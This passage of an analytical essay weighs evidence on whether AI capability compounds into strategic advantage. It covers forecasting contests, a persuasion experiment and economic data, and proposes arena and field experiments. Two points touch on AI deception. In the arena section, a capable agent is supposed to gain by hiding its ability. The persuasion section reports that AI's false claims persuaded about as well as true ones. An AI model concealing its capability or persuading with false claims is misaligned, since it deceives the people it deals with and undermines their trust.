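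The two results don't have to be equally informative. A sceptic who would multiply her odds of catastrophe by ten after the METR finding can reasonably lower them only a little if the finding doesn't appear, because she already thought it very unlikely. But if it did appear and she then decided it had never mattered, she would be protecting her belief.

Another reader of the institute's summary proposed a similar check on methods of reasoning. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. If its members trust such arguments on other subjects too, they have a general method, which may be good or bad, but trusting them only about AI looks like special pleading. Sceptics who distrust these arguments should check whether they also distrust those with reassuring conclusions, such as the claim that bottlenecks will always stop an intelligence explosion.

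Anyone who adds an assumption should say what else it predicts. If bureaucracy is what slows science down, small independent laboratories should have largely escaped the slowdown. If shared knowledge matters much more than individual intelligence, giving weak and strong AI agents the same information should shrink the gap between them. In the betting-game tournament, models that could read their opponent's strategy did better, but weaker models gained no more than stronger ones.

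## Which predictions made in advance have been tested?

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published the two clearest predictions in this dispute. They expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. AI has since roughly matched excellent human forecasters and beaten expert persuaders in text conversations, but neither result quite meets the terms of the predictions.

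### What Narayanan and Kapoor committed themselves to

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a prediction about forecasting events such as elections. This prediction applies to trained humans, "particularly teams of humans", and most of all to people with "simple automated tools". The paper's prediction about persuasion applies only when the person being persuaded gives up something they have an interest in keeping.

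Neither prediction includes a date, a probability, or the size of lead that would count as "meaningful". Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as badly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. Both results depend partly on that allowance.

### Forecasters against bots

The closest match to these terms is a series of contests run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros") faced ten AI bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, then combined each side's forecasts, usually by taking the median. The table shows the bots' average score against the Pros. Its earlier results are those collected in *AI forecasting in 2026*.

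| Contest | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a probability of 57 per cent when the Pros gave it 70. They would score −1.3 if they gave it 69 per cent.

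For four contests the prediction seemed likely to hold, and the bots even seemed to be getting worse. Then the gap between the Pros and the bots nearly closed. The Pros still won narrowly, and nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. If the bots were the better team, the interval suggests that they led by at most about 2.4 points, which is hard to call meaningful.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. This counts as outperforming people, but only in one season and against individuals rather than a team. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written shortly before the Cup ended, calls such tournaments more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

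Results from ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objects to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark leaves out what superforecasters gain by working in teams, which is the condition Narayanan and Kapoor stressed. Good Judgment has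 a commercial interest here, but the institute concedes the first objection and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

The forecasting prediction has narrowly held up. AI has not yet clearly beaten a current team of trained humans in any contest, and every contest has mixed geopolitics with other subjects.

### Is level the limit?

AI should catch up with good human forecasters whether or not they are already close to the irreducible error, so a contest held just as AI draws level can't show which side is right. The predictions differ only after that point. AI should stop improving if the forecasters are close to that error, and overtake them if they aren't.

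Some evidence hints that the limit is near. The margin of error in the Metaculus contest shrank by more than half between 2025 and 2026, on about the same number of questions, so the two teams' forecasts had become much more alike. That would happen if both were approaching the best possible answer. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. At least 442 of them did worse than the market price they could see, and none reliably did better.

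But a market price is a good forecast, not necessarily the best possible one. The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by just 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for films. The remaining error may be noise, but the post gives odds of about 70 to 30 that there is room for improvement.

Some AI forecasters also seem to make money from markets when they can choose where to bet. The Hindustan Times article reports that a developer at the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is almost 16 doublings, and the winnings came from other traders, so it is the closest example in this evidence to a reinvested strategic return. It was also the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may have played a large part. Another startup, FutureSearch,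 made a more ordinary 6 per cent on $100,000 over the summer.

Forecasting well isn't the same as planning well, because a strategist needs to know what would happen if she raised her prices or backed a rival. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts the blog consulted think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

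### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) tests something close to the persuasion prediction. People in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI.

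The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, they moved opinions by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, random members of the public by 4.7 and AI by about 13. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could be due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

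AI's lead came largely from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accuracy seems to have mattered little, since false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

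People in these tests only changed their minds about policies, which didn't require them to act against their own interest. The last experiment came closer, because people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed this kind of test. In their essay, they discuss an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus, and point out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. Sceptics who reject the £1 test are therefore applying a condition set before the experiment.

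The study doesn't show whether AI could persuade people to make a ruinous investment or hand over a password, or whether it would beat a team, a trusted friend or a negotiator in the same room. The chat software also put people at a slight disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

The evidence counts more against the reasoning behind the persuasion prediction than against the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that human performance was already near the limit. If that were true of changing people's opinions, some human should have matched the AI, but none of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average. But the AI's lead did shrink. Five to ten months later, its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The extra willingness to donate was no longer detectable after four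 and a half months.

Speed seems to explain much of AI's progress on both tasks. A forecaster writes in Telling the Future that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. The tie under equal conditions supports them if slow typing counts as one of the minor weaknesses to be allowed for. But nobody would slow the AI down in a real campaign. On the narrower question of returns to intelligence, the tie suggests that AI gained a lot from arguing faster but little from arguing better.

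### An economy that looks the same

Noah Smith wrote in a July 2026 Noahpinion essay that many people in AI safety had expected superintelligence to transform the world quickly. AI had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, and Smith has no doubt that machines smarter than people now exist. Yet he writes that people still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck. He describes productivity growth as decent but not amazing, and says long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did ten years ago.

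This is a weak test because Smith doesn't cite a dated prediction that failed. The *AI 2027* team's earliest median date for strong AGI is 2030, so an ordinary-looking 2026 doesn't contradict their forecasts. It is more of a problem for anyone who agrees with Smith that superintelligence has arrived but expected it to change everything within months.

Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions instead, reports meeting someone at a conference who would have expected much higher GDP by now if he had known how capable AI would be. Her explanation came after the fact, but Narayanan and Kapoor had published a similar one in advance. They noted that electricity did little for measured productivity until almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They also cited a survey from August 2024 in which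 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours. The unchanged economy is therefore a success for their prediction, but a small one, because a year and a half is a short time and many people who expect rapid change in the 2030s would have predicted the same.

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is very good at writing it and regulators rarely have to approve it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. If both figures described the same developers, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before. Perhaps there aren't enough people to review the code or decide what to build. Or perhaps most of the extra code isn't worth much, which would be a diminishing return in the plain sense. We can't tell from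 these figures which explanation is right, but they show that a large gain at one stage of a job can shrink before it reaches the customer, even where there is little regulation.

An economic boom wouldn't settle the dispute either, because it could come from copying and memory rather than greater intelligence. Smith thinks AI could raise productivity enormously without being much smarter than a person, since companies can run as many copies as they have computers for. AI could also record the thousands of small tricks that a firm like the German glassmaker Zeiss depends on, even though no single employee knows them all.

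### Predictions that AI would catch up

People who expect rapid AI progress have also made predictions that could have failed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contains the best-documented example. At the time, the best model had an average squared error of 0.101 on ForecastBench, and the superforecasters had 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, it reported that models had probably reached parity. The projection and the result both rely on the superforecasters' 2024 predictions, which makes the success less impressive.

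Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. That prediction depended on the choice of graph, since extending Metaculus's own series from 2024 and early 2025 would have suggested that the bots would fall further behind. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its community's forecasts by April 2026 and its Pros by mid-2027. The Cup doesn't settle the first projection, because it ranks individual entrants and not the community's combined forecast, and the second isn't due yet.

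None of these predictions required returns to compound. They were predictions that capability would keep rising at about the usual rate, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. Most predictions specific to the compounding view, such as that AI research will speed itself up or that the leading system will outgrow its rivals, have later dates or no date.

A more telling pattern may be that forecasters keep underestimating AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters earlier this summer gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, this year. The blog lists this forecast among their failures. Random noise would produce surprises in both directions, so good forecasters don't seem to be near the limit of what can be predicted, at least about AI. But AI's abilities tend to rise together, so all these misses could come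 from a single mistake.

### Who changed their mind?

The forecasting results changed at least one published opinion. Telling the Future is by a writer who said in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and who now thinks they are close. He says he had overrated hard-to-quantify judgement, which people often use because a full analysis would take too long. He has been working with Preseen, which gives him a reason to be enthusiastic, but others can check the reason he gave for changing his mind.

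Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have revisited their two predictions. Their *At a glance* lists their most important essays up to August 2026, and no title refers to either prediction, though they may have discussed them elsewhere. In a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan repeats his 2025 position that AI will transform the economy over decades because there are so many bottlenecks. Neither contest tested that position.

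Their critics, in turn, have been too quick to call the predictions false. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", without distinguishing between the two. AI's narrow loss to ten professional forecasters and its 14.7-pence lead in charitable donations falsify neither prediction. If the superforecasters return this autumn and lose clearly, the forecasting prediction will be in serious doubt, and the essay's authors would then have to say how large a lead they had meant by "meaningfully".

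## What test would tell the two views apart?

A test could tell the two views apart by raising agents' capability in several steps, up to and beyond the best human level, and recording how much more they won against capable opponents at each step. Nobody seems to have run such a test, but researchers have tried many of its parts in simulated economies, on websites and in trials with professional workers.

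### Writing the curves down

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky proposed that each side turn its position into growth curves, which relate what an agent invests to what it gets back, and say which curves it thinks past observations have ruled out. Someone would then combine the positions in one model and list which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and only then try to calculate probabilities. Because many curves may fit history, he wanted forecasts to reflect all of those curves rather than just the best fit. He admitted that if a model ruled out an intelligence explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

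Researchers have since made some testable claims about the reinvestment link. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* claims that once AI has fully automated AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of hardware. If a company fully automated its research and progress then slowed down on the same chips, that would count against the claim. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, under one version of the opposing bottleneck argument, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up on the same chips would refute that version.

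*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes and which a company could record. If the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. If every generation takes three months, only eight fit, however large the gains.

The paper also points out that recent models of self-improvement mostly describe AI that gets cheaper to run rather than more intelligent. Neither side appears to have published a curve for the outcomes link.

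### An arena with equal starting positions

Researchers could get such a curve by simulating a market with seven companies, each run by one AI agent. Six of the agents are always the same model. The seventh varies across four levels of capability, at least two of them better than the best human teams at this game. Every agent starts with the same money and documents, can read and write the same amount per simulated day, and runs as a single copy. The agents can sign contracts, form alliances and change their strategy in response to their rivals.

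Parts of this design already exist. Project Deal used real goods and GENSTRAT used unfamiliar games, but both matched agents only one against one. *DipLLM* (2025) put one agent against six copies of another in the board game Diplomacy, so the opponents stayed the same throughout each game. The single agent averaged a score of 23 per cent, where an equal share would be 14, but the players couldn't negotiate. The software from *Democratizing Diplomacy* lets almost any language model play with negotiation, so researchers could use it to add negotiation to the one-against-six design.

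*AI Agent Economics* (2026) comes close to the simulated market. Six identical agents live in a small world for 25 days and can talk privately, vote, stand for office, give each other energy and compete for work. Each starts with 38 units of energy and uses 3 a day, so without work or gifts it runs out before day 13. Every call to its language model uses another 0.08 units, so an agent with more energy can think more. The researchers registered their measure of inequality in advance. To study returns to intelligence, they would have to replace one of the six agents with a more capable one.

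*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving AI agents of unequal capability equal amounts of currency to make their markets fairer. The same rule would be useful in an experiment, because researchers want to measure the gap that opens up from an equal start. But they shouldn't measure it by how concentrated the winnings become. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one agent earns everything, rose from 0.50 to 0.66 as the number of agents grew from 8 to 64. It fell to 0.57 when the market had 16 types of task instead of 4. Agents that acted at random produced the same pattern, so intelligence can't explain it.

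The test also needs an outcome that can keep growing, because progress on any fixed test must eventually slow down, as a commenter on *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* points out. The researchers could therefore divide the seventh agent's winnings by its average rival's, since that ratio has no upper limit, and make sure the market doesn't run out of customers.

If humans play, they shouldn't know which model they face. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people used a chatbot whose description often overstated or understated its real capability, and their ratings followed the description more than the performance. An arena could likewise mislabel its agents to separate the effect of being capable from the effect of looking dangerous. If opponents ally against whichever agent has the strongest label, a capable agent that hides its ability will do much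 better than one that can't hide it.

The requirement about human performance is probably the hardest to meet. The best agent in Vending-Bench 2 earned 18 per cent of what a strong human strategy might, so a similar arena today would provide no evidence about the disputed range. Researchers would have to start with a simpler market in which agents already beat expert teams.

### An invented example

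Suppose the arena produces one of these two sets of results. The numbers are invented and show the factor by which the agent's winnings grow each time its capability doubles.

| Doubling of capability | Constant elasticity | Falling elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| First | × 1.2 | × 1.4 |
| Second | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Third | × 1.2 | × 1.05 |
| All three together | × 1.73 | × 1.76 |

The totals are almost equal, so a study that compared only the weakest and strongest agents couldn't distinguish the curves. The elasticity stays at 0.26 in the first case but falls from 0.49 to 0.07 in the second. After three more doublings, the first curve would reach 3 times the original winnings. The second would reach only about 2 times, even if each doubling still added 5 per cent.

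Both sides have to agree beforehand on what "doubling" means, because the same results might form a differently shaped curve on a different scale. They could use the time horizon, for example, if someone first created enough long tasks to measure it for the best agents.

Even a constant elasticity doesn't show that an advantage compounds. The arena would need a second stage, in which agents can spend their winnings on more thinking time or a better model. Suppose capability is proportional to what an agent spends on it and every agent has to buy it afresh each round. With an elasticity of 0.26, an agent with twice its rival's capability wins 1.2 times as much. It can then buy 1.2 times its rival's capability, and in the next round its lead is down to 1.05. The lead grows only if the elasticity of winnings with respect to capability, multiplied by the elasticity of capability with respect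 to spending, is above 1. (For safety, the agents should buy from a fixed menu of models and not retrain themselves.)

### How many games does it take?

Small advantages need a lot of data. Suppose an agent truly wins a share p of its decisive games, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting that p isn't one half, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if it is. The number of games they need is approximately

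n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Rating lead | Decisive games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |

These numbers apply only if the games are independent. If researchers play 20 games in each simulated world, and results from the same world have a correlation of 0.1, they need 2.9 times as many games, or about 2,270, to detect a 55 per cent win rate.

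Detecting a bend in the curve takes a lot of data too. Suppose the natural logarithm of an agent's winnings has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of results lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. Researchers would need about 95 worlds at each of the four levels to detect that the third doubling added less than the first in the falling curve above. *AI Agent Economics* had 12 worlds in total.

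### Registering the thresholds

Before the first game, each side should write down how likely it considers each result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the compounding side gives a 60 per cent chance to an elasticity above 0.25 at the last doubling and 10 per cent to one below 0.1, while the diminishing side gives 15 per cent and 55 per cent. An elasticity above 0.25 would then be four times as likely under the compounding view, so someone who had given that view a 10 per cent chance should move to 31 per cent. An elasticity below 0.1 would be 5.5 times as likely under the diminishing view, so someone who was 90 per cent sure of compounding should drop to 62 per cent.

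The table applies the same idea to four kinds of evidence. Neither side has agreed to these predictions, but they follow fairly naturally from the two views.

| Observation | Diminishing view predicts | Embarrassing for that view | Compounding view predicts | Embarrassing for that view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena with equal resources | Winnings level off soon after agents pass the best humans | The last doubling of capability adds as much as the first | Winnings keep rising, and reinvesting them widens the lead | Winnings stop rising although plenty is left to win |
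| Firms or laboratories get stronger or weaker models by lottery | The strongest model brings little more than the second strongest | Each better model wins a similar extra share of the market | Each better model brings a further gain that lasts | Having any AI helps, but having a better one doesn't |
| Discoveries per experiment | Better models soon need as many experiments as their predecessors | The value of discoveries per experiment keeps multiplying | Each generation learns much more from the same experiments | Discoveries increase only when experiments do |
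| Rivals a few months apart in AI progress | The leader's advantage fades when the rival gets an equally good model | A short head start brings a lasting and growing lead | The leader uses its head start to pull further ahead | Leaders gain nothing that outlasts their head start |

### Randomised access to better models

Field trials can include obstacles that a simulation leaves out. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or none. For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, the translators finished tasks 12.3 per cent faster and earned 16.1 per cent more per minute. Slower translators saved about four times as much time as faster ones.

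A second trial, Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models or none. Each year of progress in AI models reduced the time they needed by about 8 per cent. A tenfold increase in compute alone reduced it by about 6 per cent, but this could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.31). Models trained with more compute got better grades when working alone, and the best averaged above 6 out of 7. But people who used the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI.

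That flat line seems to show that people spoiled good answers, though a sceptic could cite it as evidence that extra capability brings nothing. Someone who handed in the best model's work unchanged would probably have earned the bonus for a grade of 5 or more. The rising line is more relevant to an AI system that acts on its own, and the flat one to a company whose staff rewrite everything the AI produces.

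Both trials used many levels of capability, which is rare. But the analyses assume that every tenfold increase in compute saves the same amount or the same percentage of time, so their slopes can't show whether later increases save less. The participants also had no one competing for their work.

Companies are willing to run such trials in their own operations. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to use an AI agent or not, and recorded 680,676 chats in 17 days. The trial compared one system with none, and the company gave the system to everyone the day after it ended, so nobody could see whether an advantage would have lasted.

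*Selling in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to a test that could settle the dispute, because it compares two AI models and sellers compete for customers' money. For 153 days, the experiment randomly split visitors to 100 websites between groups, including one served by Javo, an agent trained on sales conversations, and one served by an agent based on a frontier model. Both agents had the same chat window, greeting and product information. But they differ in specialised training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of general capability.

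To measure strategic returns, researchers would have to assign models to whole shops that compete with each other, rather than to individual visitors. A shop with a weaker model could then respond by cutting its prices or changing suppliers, and researchers could see whether it still lost customers to shops with stronger models. With a hundred shops and four models, only 25 shops would use each model, about a quarter of what the invented example required.

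### Discoveries per experiment

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving AI researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and recording how much they improve their algorithms. This could directly test Ho and Whitfill's guess about how much compute matters. If they are right, all their estimates of the feedback parameter r fall to a third of their original values, which puts them below 1.

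They also note that there is very little data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two ordinary ones. The trial could answer this too if it varied the AI model as well as the budget, for example with four models and two budgets. If the strongest model achieved as much with the small budget as the weakest did with the large one, intelligence would be replacing experiments. If every model stalled at the same point on the small budget, compute would be the bottleneck. The researchers should measure the total size of the improvements rather than the share of experiments that succeed, which can't exceed 100 per cent.

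Small experiments could give a misleading answer. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithms that help large models most also need the most compute to find and confirm. A small experiment might therefore miss the discoveries that matter, and only a few companies can afford a large one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by Cunningham and one of his co-authors, says that the companies could release much more of this evidence.

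### A head start by lottery

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If the rival stays three months behind, the leader is 1.7 times as capable when capability doubles every four months, and 2.8 times as capable when it doubles every two months.

A developer releasing a new model could separately test whether the leader can turn that gap into lasting power. It could choose the first companies to get the model by lottery and give it to their competitors three months later. If the first group gained customers and kept gaining them after their competitors got the model, that would support the compounding view. If its advantage disappeared within a year, that would support the diminishing view. No published trial of this kind seems to exist.

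### What if the simulation is too easy?

If the arena showed high returns, sceptics could object that it left out the obstacles that limit what intelligence can achieve in the real world. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses such simulations to study conflict, acknowledges that language models aren't state leaders, bureaucracies or publics, and that experiments on them can't replace historical research or studies of people.

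The designers could ask sceptics which obstacles they have in mind, then add those obstacles at different strengths. Permits might take a day, a month or a year, and suppliers might lie more or less often. If the curve flattened as the obstacles became realistic, the sceptics would have a much better argument than they have now. The designers should also use the arena to predict the results of the shop trial before it starts. If those predictions failed, the arena's results would deserve less weight.

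Simulated customers are a particular problem. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on people simulated by a language model are really observational studies. For example, if a clever seller offers a simulated customer an expensive watch, the model may start to play a richer customer, making the seller look more persuasive than it is. Using real customers, or simple programs with fixed budgets and tastes, would avoid this problem.

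*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), a theoretical paper, presents a model in which agents much weaker than a superintelligence stop buying from it, so it brings them no economic benefit. The arena could test this prediction. If trade between the strongest agent and the others stopped as the gap between them grew, the model would be right about that. But the strongest agent could still take the others' customers or land, even if it brought them no benefit.

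### What if it leaves no room for invention?

If the curve went flat, supporters of the compounding view could object that the test's designers had limited what a superior mind could invent. Yudkowsky calls this "returns on unknown unknowns". People in the nineteenth century didn't foresee molecular nanotechnology, and he thinks any limit people set on a smarter mind is unreliable. He argues that undiscovered possibilities should raise our estimate of what such a mind can do, because it will look for the useful ones and ignore the rest.

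Yudkowsky acknowledges that this argument seems impossible to defeat, which would make it insensitive to reality. He isn't sure what procedure could show that there were no such returns if there really were none.

An arena can at least contain things that its players don't know about. A program could give each simulated world its own chemistry, with thousands of materials and a few extremely valuable combinations, so that not even the designers know what there is to find. The researchers could then count how many combinations human teams and each level of agent discover, and measure how much the discoveries are worth in the market. If more capable agents kept finding valuable combinations that everyone else missed, that would support Yudkowsky. If they found more but won no more customers, the obstacle would be the market, not a lack of inventions.

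The agents still couldn't invent anything that the program's rules don't allow, so a flat curve in the arena would be weaker evidence against the compounding view than a flat curve in the field. Supporters of that view can allow for this in advance by giving a flat curve in the arena a fairly high probability even if their view is true. But the probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so they would have to give a rising curve a lower probability, and a rising curve would then support their view less.
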